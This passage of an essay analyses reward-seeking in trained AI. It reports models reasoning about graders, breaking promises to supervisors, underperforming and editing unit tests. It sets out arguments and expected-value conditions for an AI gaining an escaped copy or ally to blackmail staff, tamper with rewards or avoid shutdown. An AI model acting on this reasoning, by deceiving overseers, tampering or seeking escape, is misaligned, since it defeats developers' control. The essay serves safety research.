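| 1 in 1,000 | about 2,530 | 26 |
| 1 in a million | about 2.5 million | about 25,000 |

For rare strategies, the number of tasks needed is roughly proportional to the rarity, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The essay's more detailed model, in which skills improve during training, also has a nearly straight boundary between the two outcomes on such a graph. The result held in simulations where tasks differed in difficulty and practice transferred better between similar tasks.

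The prediction assumes that, across those tasks, reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as task-specific skill. Neither assumption is certain. Knowing what a test checks may add little to knowing how to program, and graders for essays, games and code may have little in common.

The model also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that the effects of transfer simply add up, and that both approaches could eventually reach a perfect score. One commenter objected that it ignores the effort needed to learn a skill. If reasoning about the grader works only when the agent can already do the task, the agent might gain more from developing the task skill further. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic, like reward-seeking, helps on many tasks, so varied training could favour harmless general skills too. The essay's proposed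 experiments would train language models with measurable skill gaps and transfer rates, first on single tasks and then on groups of tasks.

### Reasoning about graders in real models

The toy model was partly a response to an observation in real training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test, and that writing this affected how often it misbehaved.

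*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this reasoning through a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that was aimed at improving the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share on ability tests stayed at zero. Broader reasoning about graders, rewards and oversight, which the paper calls *metagaming*, rose on both kinds of test.

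In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The observed rate of reward hacking in the training tasks also remained very low, so the increase didn't require much successful cheating. That fits the idea that thinking about the grader is useful even when the model does honest work.

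Metagaming didn't consistently make behaviour worse either. In a test that invited the model to give a safety board false answers about its own wish for power, the rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. What happened after safety training varied:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misconduct before | Misconduct in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
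| Underperforming to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

The first row could show that the model acquired better motives, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI says it is still working on ways to tell these apart. Outside tests, reviewers confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled and 0.01% of internal coding conversations.

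In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model reasons about being graded at significant rates and doesn't always put this reasoning into words. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader in the internal activations of another model, Fable 5, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, which researchers can't establish from a written remark about graders.

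### Changing a model's beliefs about the grader

If a model is seeking reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues tested this by altering those beliefs. Simply telling the model what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. GPT-5.5 treated one stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

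The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a grader's preferences. Documents about the grader alone gave misleading results, since a model that wanted to please users might assume that users shared the grader's taste. Each set therefore gave the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned, for example, that the grader likes double quotation marks and users like single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

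R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

A positive result means the model follows the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used the same difference in log-odds so that rates close to 0% or 100% wouldn't hide an effect.

The method was applied to four checkpoints from o3's training. On average across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew during training relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, but results were mixed in the other two.

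In another experiment, the invented documents concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish the task. The figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
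| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so it didn't learn to lie from them. The documents made it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. The test about falsifying records showed a similar difference.

These results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the extra training could have changed the models in unintended ways. A simpler measure also changed less. When the prompt included information about the grader, the two checkpoints compared wrote about the grader in 30% and 32% of cases. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* does report a trend similar to the main finding. As training went on, a model increasingly relied on hints about reward over direct instructions.

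Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing unit tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain the change. In terms of the behavioural selection model, at least the trained gpt-oss-120b looks more like a fitness-seeker than a kludge.

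The method can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that pursues it to protect another goal, because both change their behaviour when they learn what the grader rewards.

### The health app

In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes used a health app to separate the question of whether an AI wants reward from the question of whether it is dangerous. Someone wants to be healthier and builds a powerful agent with a reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Byrnes describes three caricatured results:

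- The agent seizes its own reward signal, sets it as high as possible and eliminates anyone who could interfere.
- The agent maximises the measured quantities by forcing the user to exercise for ever, and stops anyone from switching it off or rescuing the user.
- The agent suggests exercise routines and encourages the user, as intended.

Only the agent that seizes the reward signal wants reward itself, but the one that imprisons the user is also a disaster. The essay's author replied that a reward-seeker could also behave as intended if it expected a good grader to approve. Knowing whether an agent seeks reward therefore isn't enough to predict how it will treat the user.

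Byrnes added that the discussion was mixing up whether an agent has foresight with whether it treats the reward process as fixed or as something to alter. An agent can treat the process either way, with or without foresight.

| | Treats the reward process as something to alter | Treats the reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Hides its intentions until it can seize the reward signal | Hides its intentions until it can control the user |
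| Doesn't plan ahead | Tampers slightly by chance, earns reward and gradually tampers more | Pressures the user slightly by chance, earns reward and gradually turns to threats |

His argument about outside allies applies to both agents that plan ahead. The agent that imprisons the user may never think about reward, but it wants high step counts and a steady heart rate. A copy of itself with money and computing power could help it get them and keep the user from escaping. Turner's essay includes a similar observation by Quintin Pope, that an AI with no desire for reward would probably still want control of the reward button, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values.

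The agent therefore doesn't need an explicit desire for reward, but it must care about results that an ally could affect. It must also be able to foresee that effect or have discovered it by chance in training. A memorised table of good actions meets neither condition, and a patchwork of habits for passing tests may not meet them either.

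## Why an outside ally raises reward under many objectives

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes imagines an AI in a laboratory that would love to have a copy of itself loose on the internet, gathering money, computing power and influence. He calls the copy a "friend on the outside" and argues that it would raise the AI's score on almost anything a reward function might measure. His statement of the argument takes a few sentences, but it needs at least five premises:

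1. Training produces an agent that pursues what its reward function measures, or something closely tied to it.
2. More money, labour or computing power would produce more of what the agent pursues.
3. An ally outside the laboratory could get those resources, and the agent couldn't get them alone.
4. The ally would spend them on the agent's aim, and soon enough to affect the score.
5. The expected gain would exceed the cost of getting the ally and the risk of getting caught.

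Byrnes defends premise 1 at length and illustrates premise 2 with three examples, but he says little about the others.

### What the ally adds in three cases

Suppose training has made an agent want to win at video games. In Byrnes's example, its ally buys a lot of computing power, runs its own experiments, and breaks back into the laboratory to update the agent's network. If the agent instead wants to write a great scientific paper, the ally can run the experiments, hire human ghostwriters, and buy more computing power. If the agent wants its reward signal set as high as possible (known as wireheading), the ally can blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting it to the maximum.

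Only the third agent has to want reward itself. Byrnes expects that the second only wants to impress the people grading its paper, though he is open to the possibility that it wants to write a good one.

The paper is the most convincing of the three illustrations of premise 2, because more experiments and expertise nearly always help with research. An ally is less reliably useful in games, since an agent that already wins every game gains nothing from one, though an agent playing for the highest possible score might. An ally would be no use for some rewards, such as a reward for keeping answers short. Byrnes's "almost" allows for these exceptions, and formal results on power are attempts to establish how common they are.

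### Helpers in an earlier argument

The idea that an agent could profit from outside help predates Byrnes's post. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached it in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) by asking what an agent can learn about its goal from the rewards it receives.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen starts by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect the reward, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. Its reward might be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera.

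The agent could test its hypotheses about what determines its reward by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Its reward would rise to 1 although the world was no better, which would support the hypothesis that the reward depends on what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the idea that the designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. An agent that plans for the long term then has a reason to take control of the camera.

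To that end, an agent with an internet connection could create helpers that nobody monitors, and a helper could then provide the agent's reward in place of the human operator. Towards AI's explanatory article *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* quotes the passage that describes this.

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen counts six assumptions behind the paper's conclusion. In plain terms, they are:

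- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It understands when an experiment is worth its cost, and acts accordingly.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
- Testing one against the other is cheap.
- With a rich enough range of actions, some way of intervening in the reward probably exists.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker ones, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

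Critics mostly accepted the assumption about hypotheses but, like Turner, questioned what would motivate the agent. That objection is weaker here than against trained neural networks, because the paper defines its agent as one that chooses actions by predicting reward.

The assumption about initial bias is also doubtful for language models. A model that has read a lot of human writing might find "they want the world to be better" a much more natural interpretation of its reward than "they want the camera to see a 1". Towards AI notes that the assumption about a rich range of actions fails for simple systems that can do only a few things. Cohen's essay assigns a probability to each assumption and aims to show that the overall chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is above 35%.

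Byrnes's version leaves out much of this. His agent can want a great paper without ever considering what its reward refers to, so Turner's objection weakens his argument less. But his argument requires the ally to be useful for whatever the agent happens to want, whereas Cohen's requires only that the ally help control a signal.

### Where an ally could intervene

The three examples raise the score in different ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, provide the distinctions. In simplified form, they write the reward an agent receives as

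reward = R(O(s; θ_O); θ_R)

Here s is the state of the world, O is the observation that reaches the reward function, θ_O describes how observations relate to the world, and θ_R is the setting of the reward function. An agent changes s when it does the task better. Changing θ_O is *input tampering*, and changing θ_R is *reward function tampering*.

A small grid where the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area illustrates both kinds of tampering. In one version, certain tiles switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. The highest-scoring policy sets both rewards to +1 and then pushes both kinds of object into the goal area. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It scores best by filling its view with fakes and walking to the goal area.

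The blackmailing ally tampers with the reward function, and an ally that covers Cohen's camera tampers with the function's input. The paper writer's ally improves the result if the designers only wanted a paper. If they wanted the agent to become a better scientist, using ghostwriters would defeat the purpose. That would be ordinary reward hacking, with no tampering involved. The game player's ally rewrites the agent so that it plays better, an effect the formula leaves out.

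Everitt and colleagues describe agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper. In one, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. By that standard, it gains nothing if somebody later sets every reward to the maximum, so the blackmailer has nothing to offer it.

Such an agent might still want an ally to protect its present reward function from correction, because a corrected agent would stop pursuing its present aims. A variant that plans as if its reward function would never change avoids this, but only under certain assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. Neither design changes the case of the paper writer, whose ally raises the score that the existing reward function gives to accurate inputs. Everitt and colleagues exclude this kind of case from their study.

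They say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. By that definition, gaining an ally is an instrumental goal in all three of Byrnes's examples. But the definition only compares what happens with and without the ally, so what the agent gives up to gain the ally has to be worked out separately.

### When seeking an ally pays

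Let D be the amount by which a successful ally would raise the agent's reward, k the cost of getting one, q the probability that the developers catch the agent trying, and c the penalty if they do. The agent pays k in any case, gains D with probability 1 − q, and loses c with probability q. Seeking the ally therefore raises expected reward when

(1 − q)D > k + qc

This is the earlier condition for profitable rule-breaking with a fixed loss of reward added. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities. They assume a reward between 0 and 1, with k = 0.02, q = 0.05 and c = 1.

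| Gain from the ally (D) | Net gain | Highest q at which seeking it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.12 | 15% |
| 0.1 | +0.025 | about 7% |
| 0.01 | −0.06 | never |

The break-even gain is about 0.074. Below that, the agent gets more reward by continuing its task. Byrnes's claim is about an agent that is certain it won't be caught, so q is zero and the condition becomes D > k. Even then, an ally that adds 0.01 to the reward isn't worth losing 0.02 to get.

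An agent would act on its own estimates of these quantities, which might be wrong. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that overconfidence may be common in current AI systems, which confidently attempt problems too ambitious for them to finish reliably in one go. An overconfident agent might seek an ally even when the true odds were against it, so developers couldn't rely on unfavourable odds to deter it.

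### Rewards near their ceiling

If the highest possible reward is 1 and the agent already expects a reward of u, an ally can add at most 1 − u. With the illustrative figures, an agent that expects more than about 0.93 has no reason to seek an ally. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about tampering, noting that an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward gains nothing by changing it.

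The relevant u is the most reward the agent can get without an ally, including by cheating. The coding agent from the earlier examples earns 0.8 by honest work, so a perfect ally would add 0.2 and the agent would benefit from seeking one. If the agent can also rewrite its tests unnoticed, it earns 1.0 without help and the ally adds nothing. If a developer then closes this loophole, the agent is back to 0.8 and the ally is useful again. Many tasks in current training have loopholes that are much easier to exploit than a conspiracy is to arrange, so the ally argument applies mainly to hard tasks with good graders.

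In their account of the paper for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors argue that an agent that already controls its reward will never stop trying to make that control more secure, even if the reward has a ceiling. The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, which slightly raises the probability of keeping the maximum reward forever.

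How much such small gains matter depends on how long the agent expects to collect them and on what it could lose. Suppose an ally adds only 0.01 per episode but does so in every future episode, while k and c still apply only once. Seeking the ally then gives a net gain from the eighth episode on. However, a long horizon doesn't favour the ally if getting caught means losing all later rewards, because the penalty then grows with the number of episodes too. A 5% chance of losing nearly all its reward outweighs a 1% improvement over any period, so the agent would need to get the risk below about 1%.

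### Help that arrives before scoring ends

An ally that needs a month to earn money can't help an agent whose reward arrives within the hour. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Shah argues that a reward always covers actions from some limited period, T, so training should favour seeking power only insofar as it increases reward within T. He thinks T is currently too short for seeking power to help, and says Byrnes should conclude that scheming "might happen" instead of calling the approach doomed.

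Another commenter expects T to grow a great deal. Many of the most valuable tasks seem to depend on long memory and are hard to break into small pieces, so companies may end up scoring work that takes a year or even ten, such as running a business. A year would give an ally plenty of time to act.

Byrnes, by contrast, says that in a brain-like system no fixed T connects the training history to how far ahead the agent plans. He gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a 30-year career plan.

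Byrnes first claimed that an outside ally would raise the score on whatever the reward function measures. Help that arrives after scoring ends doesn't raise that score. An agent might still want such help, but only because its learned desires extend beyond the period scored in training, which is a different argument.

Designers can also try to ensure that outside help never increases reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) defines a policy's value as the expected sum of rewards in the current episode only. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent of this kind that learns partly from a human mentor. They prove that it comes to earn at least as much reward as the mentor while relying on the mentor less and less. Under a further assumption, which they examine empirically,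 it also eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward. D is then zero, and the agent has no incentive to give anything up to gain an ally. However, its designers must choose tasks whose results they can judge without letting the outside world influence the reward.

### Whether a copy would help the original

Byrnes assumes that the escaped copy will use its resources for whatever the AI in the laboratory wants. That depends on how the original's desire is framed. If the agent wants a certain great paper to exist, an exact copy wants the same thing, and both can work towards it. But if the agent wants its own reward to be high, the copy wants high reward for itself, not for the original. Once outside, it could set up its own reward signal and ignore the original.

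| What the agent wants | What an ally could do | Would an exact copy want the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| A great paper to exist | Do the research | Yes |
| To win games itself | Pay for training | No, it would want to win its own |
| Its own reward at maximum | Coerce the staff | No, it would want its own reward |

This creates a difficulty for the wireheading example. An ally with power over the staff could raise the agent's reward to the ceiling, but the agent's copy has no motive to help it. With a possible gain of 0.2 and the illustrative losses, creating the copy raises the agent's expected reward only if the copy is at least 37% likely to be loyal. This assumes that a disloyal copy does nothing. The threshold would be higher if a disloyal copy competed for the same computing power or drew attention to the escape.

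The original might make the copy promise to help, but once the copy has left, it gains nothing by keeping the promise unless it values promises or expects to need the original later. The original could instead create a helper that isn't an exact copy and give it the goal "raise the original's reward". This would solve the problem in principle, but the original would have to give another AI a goal that stayed reliable as that AI gained power, which its own developers have failed to do.

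Allies can also trade with the agent. A person or another AI might offer it a high reward in return for help with their own project, even if neither side shares the other's aims. Redwood Research considers this a real danger with AI systems whose desires take little to satisfy, because adversaries who want to take power from the developers could use those desires to manipulate the systems. The agent would still have to trust the other party to deliver the reward.

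### Giving the agent what it wants

If outsiders can get an agent's help using few resources, so can its developers. Redwood Research proposes that developers satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources and doesn't make the AI much less useful or more ambitious. They could give a reward-seeker a reward of 1 at the end of every task unless it is caught undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work. Some reward-seekers might care only that the developers compute a training update from that reward, in which case the developers could compute the update and never deploy the resulting model.

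To set the payment, developers would offer the AI a choice on real tasks between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with, say, a 99% chance of the outcome it most wants among those they can easily provide. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. In theory, an AI whose preferences were all easy to satisfy would then try to seize control only if it thought its chance of success was above 99% multiplied by its confidence that the developers will keep paying. That threshold is 99% if it trusts them completely, but falls to about 50% if it has only 50% trust.

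The payment raises u in the condition to about 0.99, so an ally can add at most 0.01, as in the last row of the first table. The agent also has more to lose if it is caught, because it would lose the payment. Even if the agent gave up nothing to get an ally, seeking one would be worthwhile only if the risk of detection were below about 1%.

The AI may not cooperate in setting the payment, because it might suspect that the offer is a test or fear that developers will trust it less if it admits to wanting reward. The proposal's author tried a small version on Claude 4.6 Opus, with a charity donation as the guaranteed payment. In one of two attempts the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. It generally denied having such preferences, and the author was unsure how much to believe it.

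A satisfied AI may also work less hard. If it receives 0.99 for any harmless attempt, it has little reason to keep debugging after its code fails for the tenth time. More training could restore its effort, but might also teach it to care less about that reward. However, an AI that was mostly helpful aside from wanting reward might do better work on tasks that are hard to check, because it would no longer need to think about the grader.

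Satisfying an AI's easily satisfied desires can also leave worse ones driving its behaviour. In the essay's example, 90% of an AI's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is ambitious and misaligned. Once the easy desires are met, nearly all its remaining goals are ambitious, although it is still more deterred by the risk of getting caught than a thoroughly ambitious AI would be. The author doesn't expect the method to restrain systems vastly more powerful than humanity.

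The method suits the wireheading agent best, and that agent's copies were already unlikely to help it. It offers much less to the paper writer, whose copies would share its aim, because developers can record a reward of 1 instantly but can't hand over a great scientific discovery. Redwood Research also lists desires about distant places and the far future as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over either.

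## Formal results on options and power

Byrnes claims that an outside ally would help with almost any objective. Testing this claim mathematically requires specifying the range of possible objectives, the choices open to the agent, and what "almost any" means.

The claim is an instance of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain means are useful for a very wide range of ends. Stephen Omohundro advanced it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources and information. Tarsney suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that many of these are forms of power. A machine can't pursue any goal once it is switched off, and it can pursue most goals more effectively with more money.

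### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the idea into theorems. They consider an environment with finitely many states and a reward for each state. For a given reward function R, let V*(s) be the highest return the agent can get from state s. They define the power of a state by averaging over many possible reward functions:

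POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer influence that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite even when the discount factor γ is close to 1 and later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of one state. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the better one, which gives it a power of 2/3. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

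An action can lead to more power without being optimal for most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3. This is possible because power measures how much reward the agent can get on average across reward functions, so large gains under a few can outweigh small losses under many others. A claim about "almost any objective" concerns the number of objectives, so it needs a separate proof from a claim about power.

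### Swapping the rewards

Suppose that gaining an ally lets the agent reach any one of three final outcomes, while declining leaves it with a fourth. The agent cares only about the final outcome, and the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that reaching the best outcome requires gaining the ally.

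The draws don't have to be independent. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Declining gets the highest reward in six of them, and an outcome that needs the ally gets it in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues' proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes declining best, swapping the reward for declining with the reward for one of the ally's outcomes produces a reward function that makes gaining the ally best. Different reward functions remain different after this swap, so each one that favours declining has its own counterpart that favours the ally. The proof does this within an *orbit*, the set of all reward functions obtainable by shuffling one function's rewards among the states. "Most reward functions" means that in every orbit, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

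The swap works only if the larger set contains a relabelled copy of everything the smaller set offers. If the agent discounts later rewards, the copy must also match the timing of each visit to a state, and exact matches are rare in real environments. The condition is much easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then only the states where it can end up matter.

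In *Pac-Man*, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. If an agent maximises long-run average reward, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it best to avoid the ghost. The same holds for shutdown if the environment represents it as a state the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

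An agent with γ = 0 maximises only its next reward. If gaining an ally and declining one each lead to a single next state, the two choices are equally likely to be the better one, however many outcomes the ally would make available later. The theorem therefore applies to an ally only if the agent looks far enough ahead to benefit from the help.

### Retargetable decision-makers

Trained agents rarely find the best possible policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They consider any procedure whose decisions depend on an adjustable setting, such as the reward function a developer gives to a training algorithm.

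Such a procedure is *retargetable* from declining to gaining an ally if reshuffling its settings can turn every case of declining into a case of gaining one. If n different reshufflings do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings in each orbit lead to gaining the ally as to declining. In the example with three outcomes on the ally's side, n is 3, and the share of settings that lead to gaining the ally is again at least 75%. A procedure that declines whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

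Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to illustrate how an algorithm's ability affects whether changing its rewards changes its behaviour. An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms did not affect its behaviour. A better explorer could reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stayed in the first room because a key there was worth more, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword would make it leave. The researchers speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they improve.

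The result also depends on whether the settings reward individual actions or final outcomes. Suppose the player in the first room has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the settings reward actions, four in five settings favour a different action, and the player dies. If they reward outcomes, most favour survival, because the player can reach many more outcomes by staying alive. Gaining an ally might require one unusual action out of hundreds, so counting actions would suggest that agents rarely gain one, even though they could usually do so by a count of outcomes.

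### Goals that training leaves open

Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many of the goals an agent could have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that remain. A goal is *training-compatible* if the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal for that goal. In the game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, both "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are training-compatible.

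The rewards of states that the agent never visited in training don't affect whether a goal is training-compatible, so they can be swapped freely. In a new situation, the agent may be able to either shut down or continue. Any goal that favours shutting down can be changed by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new goal favours continuing, because repeated visits to that state are worth more than a single visit to the shutdown state. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 75% for three states and 99% for 99.

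The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is picked at random from the goals compatible with training, and that the agent cannot reach any state from training once it is in the new situation. The last assumption fits poorly when the agent can accept or decline an outside ally, because an agent that declines can usually return to its familiar work. Training has already shaped how much the agent values that work, so the reward for declining can no longer be freely exchanged with other rewards.

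Suppose declining has a fixed value v, while the n outcomes on the ally's side still have random values between 0 and 1. The probability that at least one of them is better than declining is then 1 − vⁿ.

| Value of declining | One outcome with the ally | Three outcomes | Ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 14% | 40% |

With enough extra options, even a well-rewarded agent will probably prefer to have the ally. But the number of extra options needed rises quickly with v. The figures in the table are also only as realistic as the assumption that unfamiliar outcomes have random values.

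### Rewards for states and rewards for histories

All these proofs swap rewards between outcomes or states. They can fail if the reward depends on the agent's actions or on its whole *history*, meaning everything that happens and that the agent does.

In 2018, Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour can be optimal for an agent with preferences over whole histories. For any policy, one can write a reward that gives 1 to histories in which every action follows that policy and 0 to all others. The policy is then optimal, whether the agent gains an ally, declines one or spins in circles.

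Byrnes illustrates this point in *Reward Function Design* with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer keeps paying a cent to exchange a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and then another cent to change back. This wastes money if the customer cares only about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

In the ally example, suppose the agent gains or declines the ally and then chooses one of three further actions. These lead to three different outcomes if it has the ally, but all lead to the same outcome if it doesn't. There are therefore four outcomes but six histories, three with the ally and three without. If each history has an independent random reward, the history with the highest reward includes the ally only 50% of the time. More generally, if the agent always has the same number of actions available, every first action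 leads to the same number of histories, so counting histories gives no first action an advantage.

Byrnes's category of behaviourist rewards includes rewards for actions as well as for outcomes, so the theorems don't apply to all of it. They apply better to a reward for passing tests or winning games than to a learned judge's score for the wording of an answer. However, the judge is a program running in the world. If training makes an agent want the judge to output high scores, the agent's goal concerns a state of the world, and an ally that could alter the judge would again be useful.

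An agent's goals can also combine outcomes with histories. Byrnes imagines an AI that rates each plan on whether the universe will end up with many paperclips and whether humans will remain in control. The word "remain" matters because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could disempower them now and restore their power later. Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to have some preferences about the distant future, so he doesn't think developers can avoid the problem by removing all such preferences.

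Tarsney considers an agent averse to seeking power. If the aversion is strong enough, the agent won't seek power even when it would be useful. But if nothing is known about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion, so agents may still choose power more often than not. Training can change this balance if it consistently penalises attempts to gain power, but only for attempts the grader can detect.

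### Criticisms from decision theory

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving the agent's present desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes a third, towards "choices which afford more choices later on". Gallow doubts that these tendencies add up to a general pursuit of power. He also warns that some definitions of power make the thesis empty. If power means the ability to achieve one's goals without giving anything up, it is useful by definition.

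Tarsney replies with a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's goals. Each situation offers the agent a set of *lotteries*, or assignments of probabilities to outcomes. One situation gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and more. A randomly chosen agent is then more likely than not to prefer the situation with more power. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the situation with more power and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get it. Tarsney admits that the proofs are elementary, but this willingness to accept a loss or risk is a prediction about behaviour.

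Few real choices meet this definition, since gaining one option usually means losing another. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what an agent with random goals will probably choose. A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The table shows the probability of an outcome the agent likes.

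| What the agent likes | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All but one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the best. The first would therefore prefer an ally that mainly protects it from shutdown, and the second would prefer one that funds ambitious projects. Tarsney thinks the ranking problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any agent would value the ability to bring about almost any outcome. He expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world with many powerful parties.

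### Does usefulness lead to pursuit?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates Bostrom's claim that certain means would increase the chance of achieving many different goals from his claim that many agents would pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Even an agent that wants some power might not want enough of it to disempower humanity.

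Byrnes's point that agents trained on behaviourist rewards would lack human social instincts may answer this, but it is a claim about what training produces, and the power-seeking theorems don't establish it.

In Thorstad's most damaging example, a thought experiment he calls Dreamland, developers add a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then solve the shutdown problem by telling agents about Dreamland. The natural reply is that an intelligent agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so their number is irrelevant. But if so, representing shutdown as a single state is little evidence of whether the agent would avoid it.

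The same objection applies to the ally's three outcomes. If they are three slightly different versions of one scientific paper and the agent values them equally, they count as one outcome and the 75% falls to 50%. A defender of the theorems could count only outcomes that the agent values differently, but that requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary.

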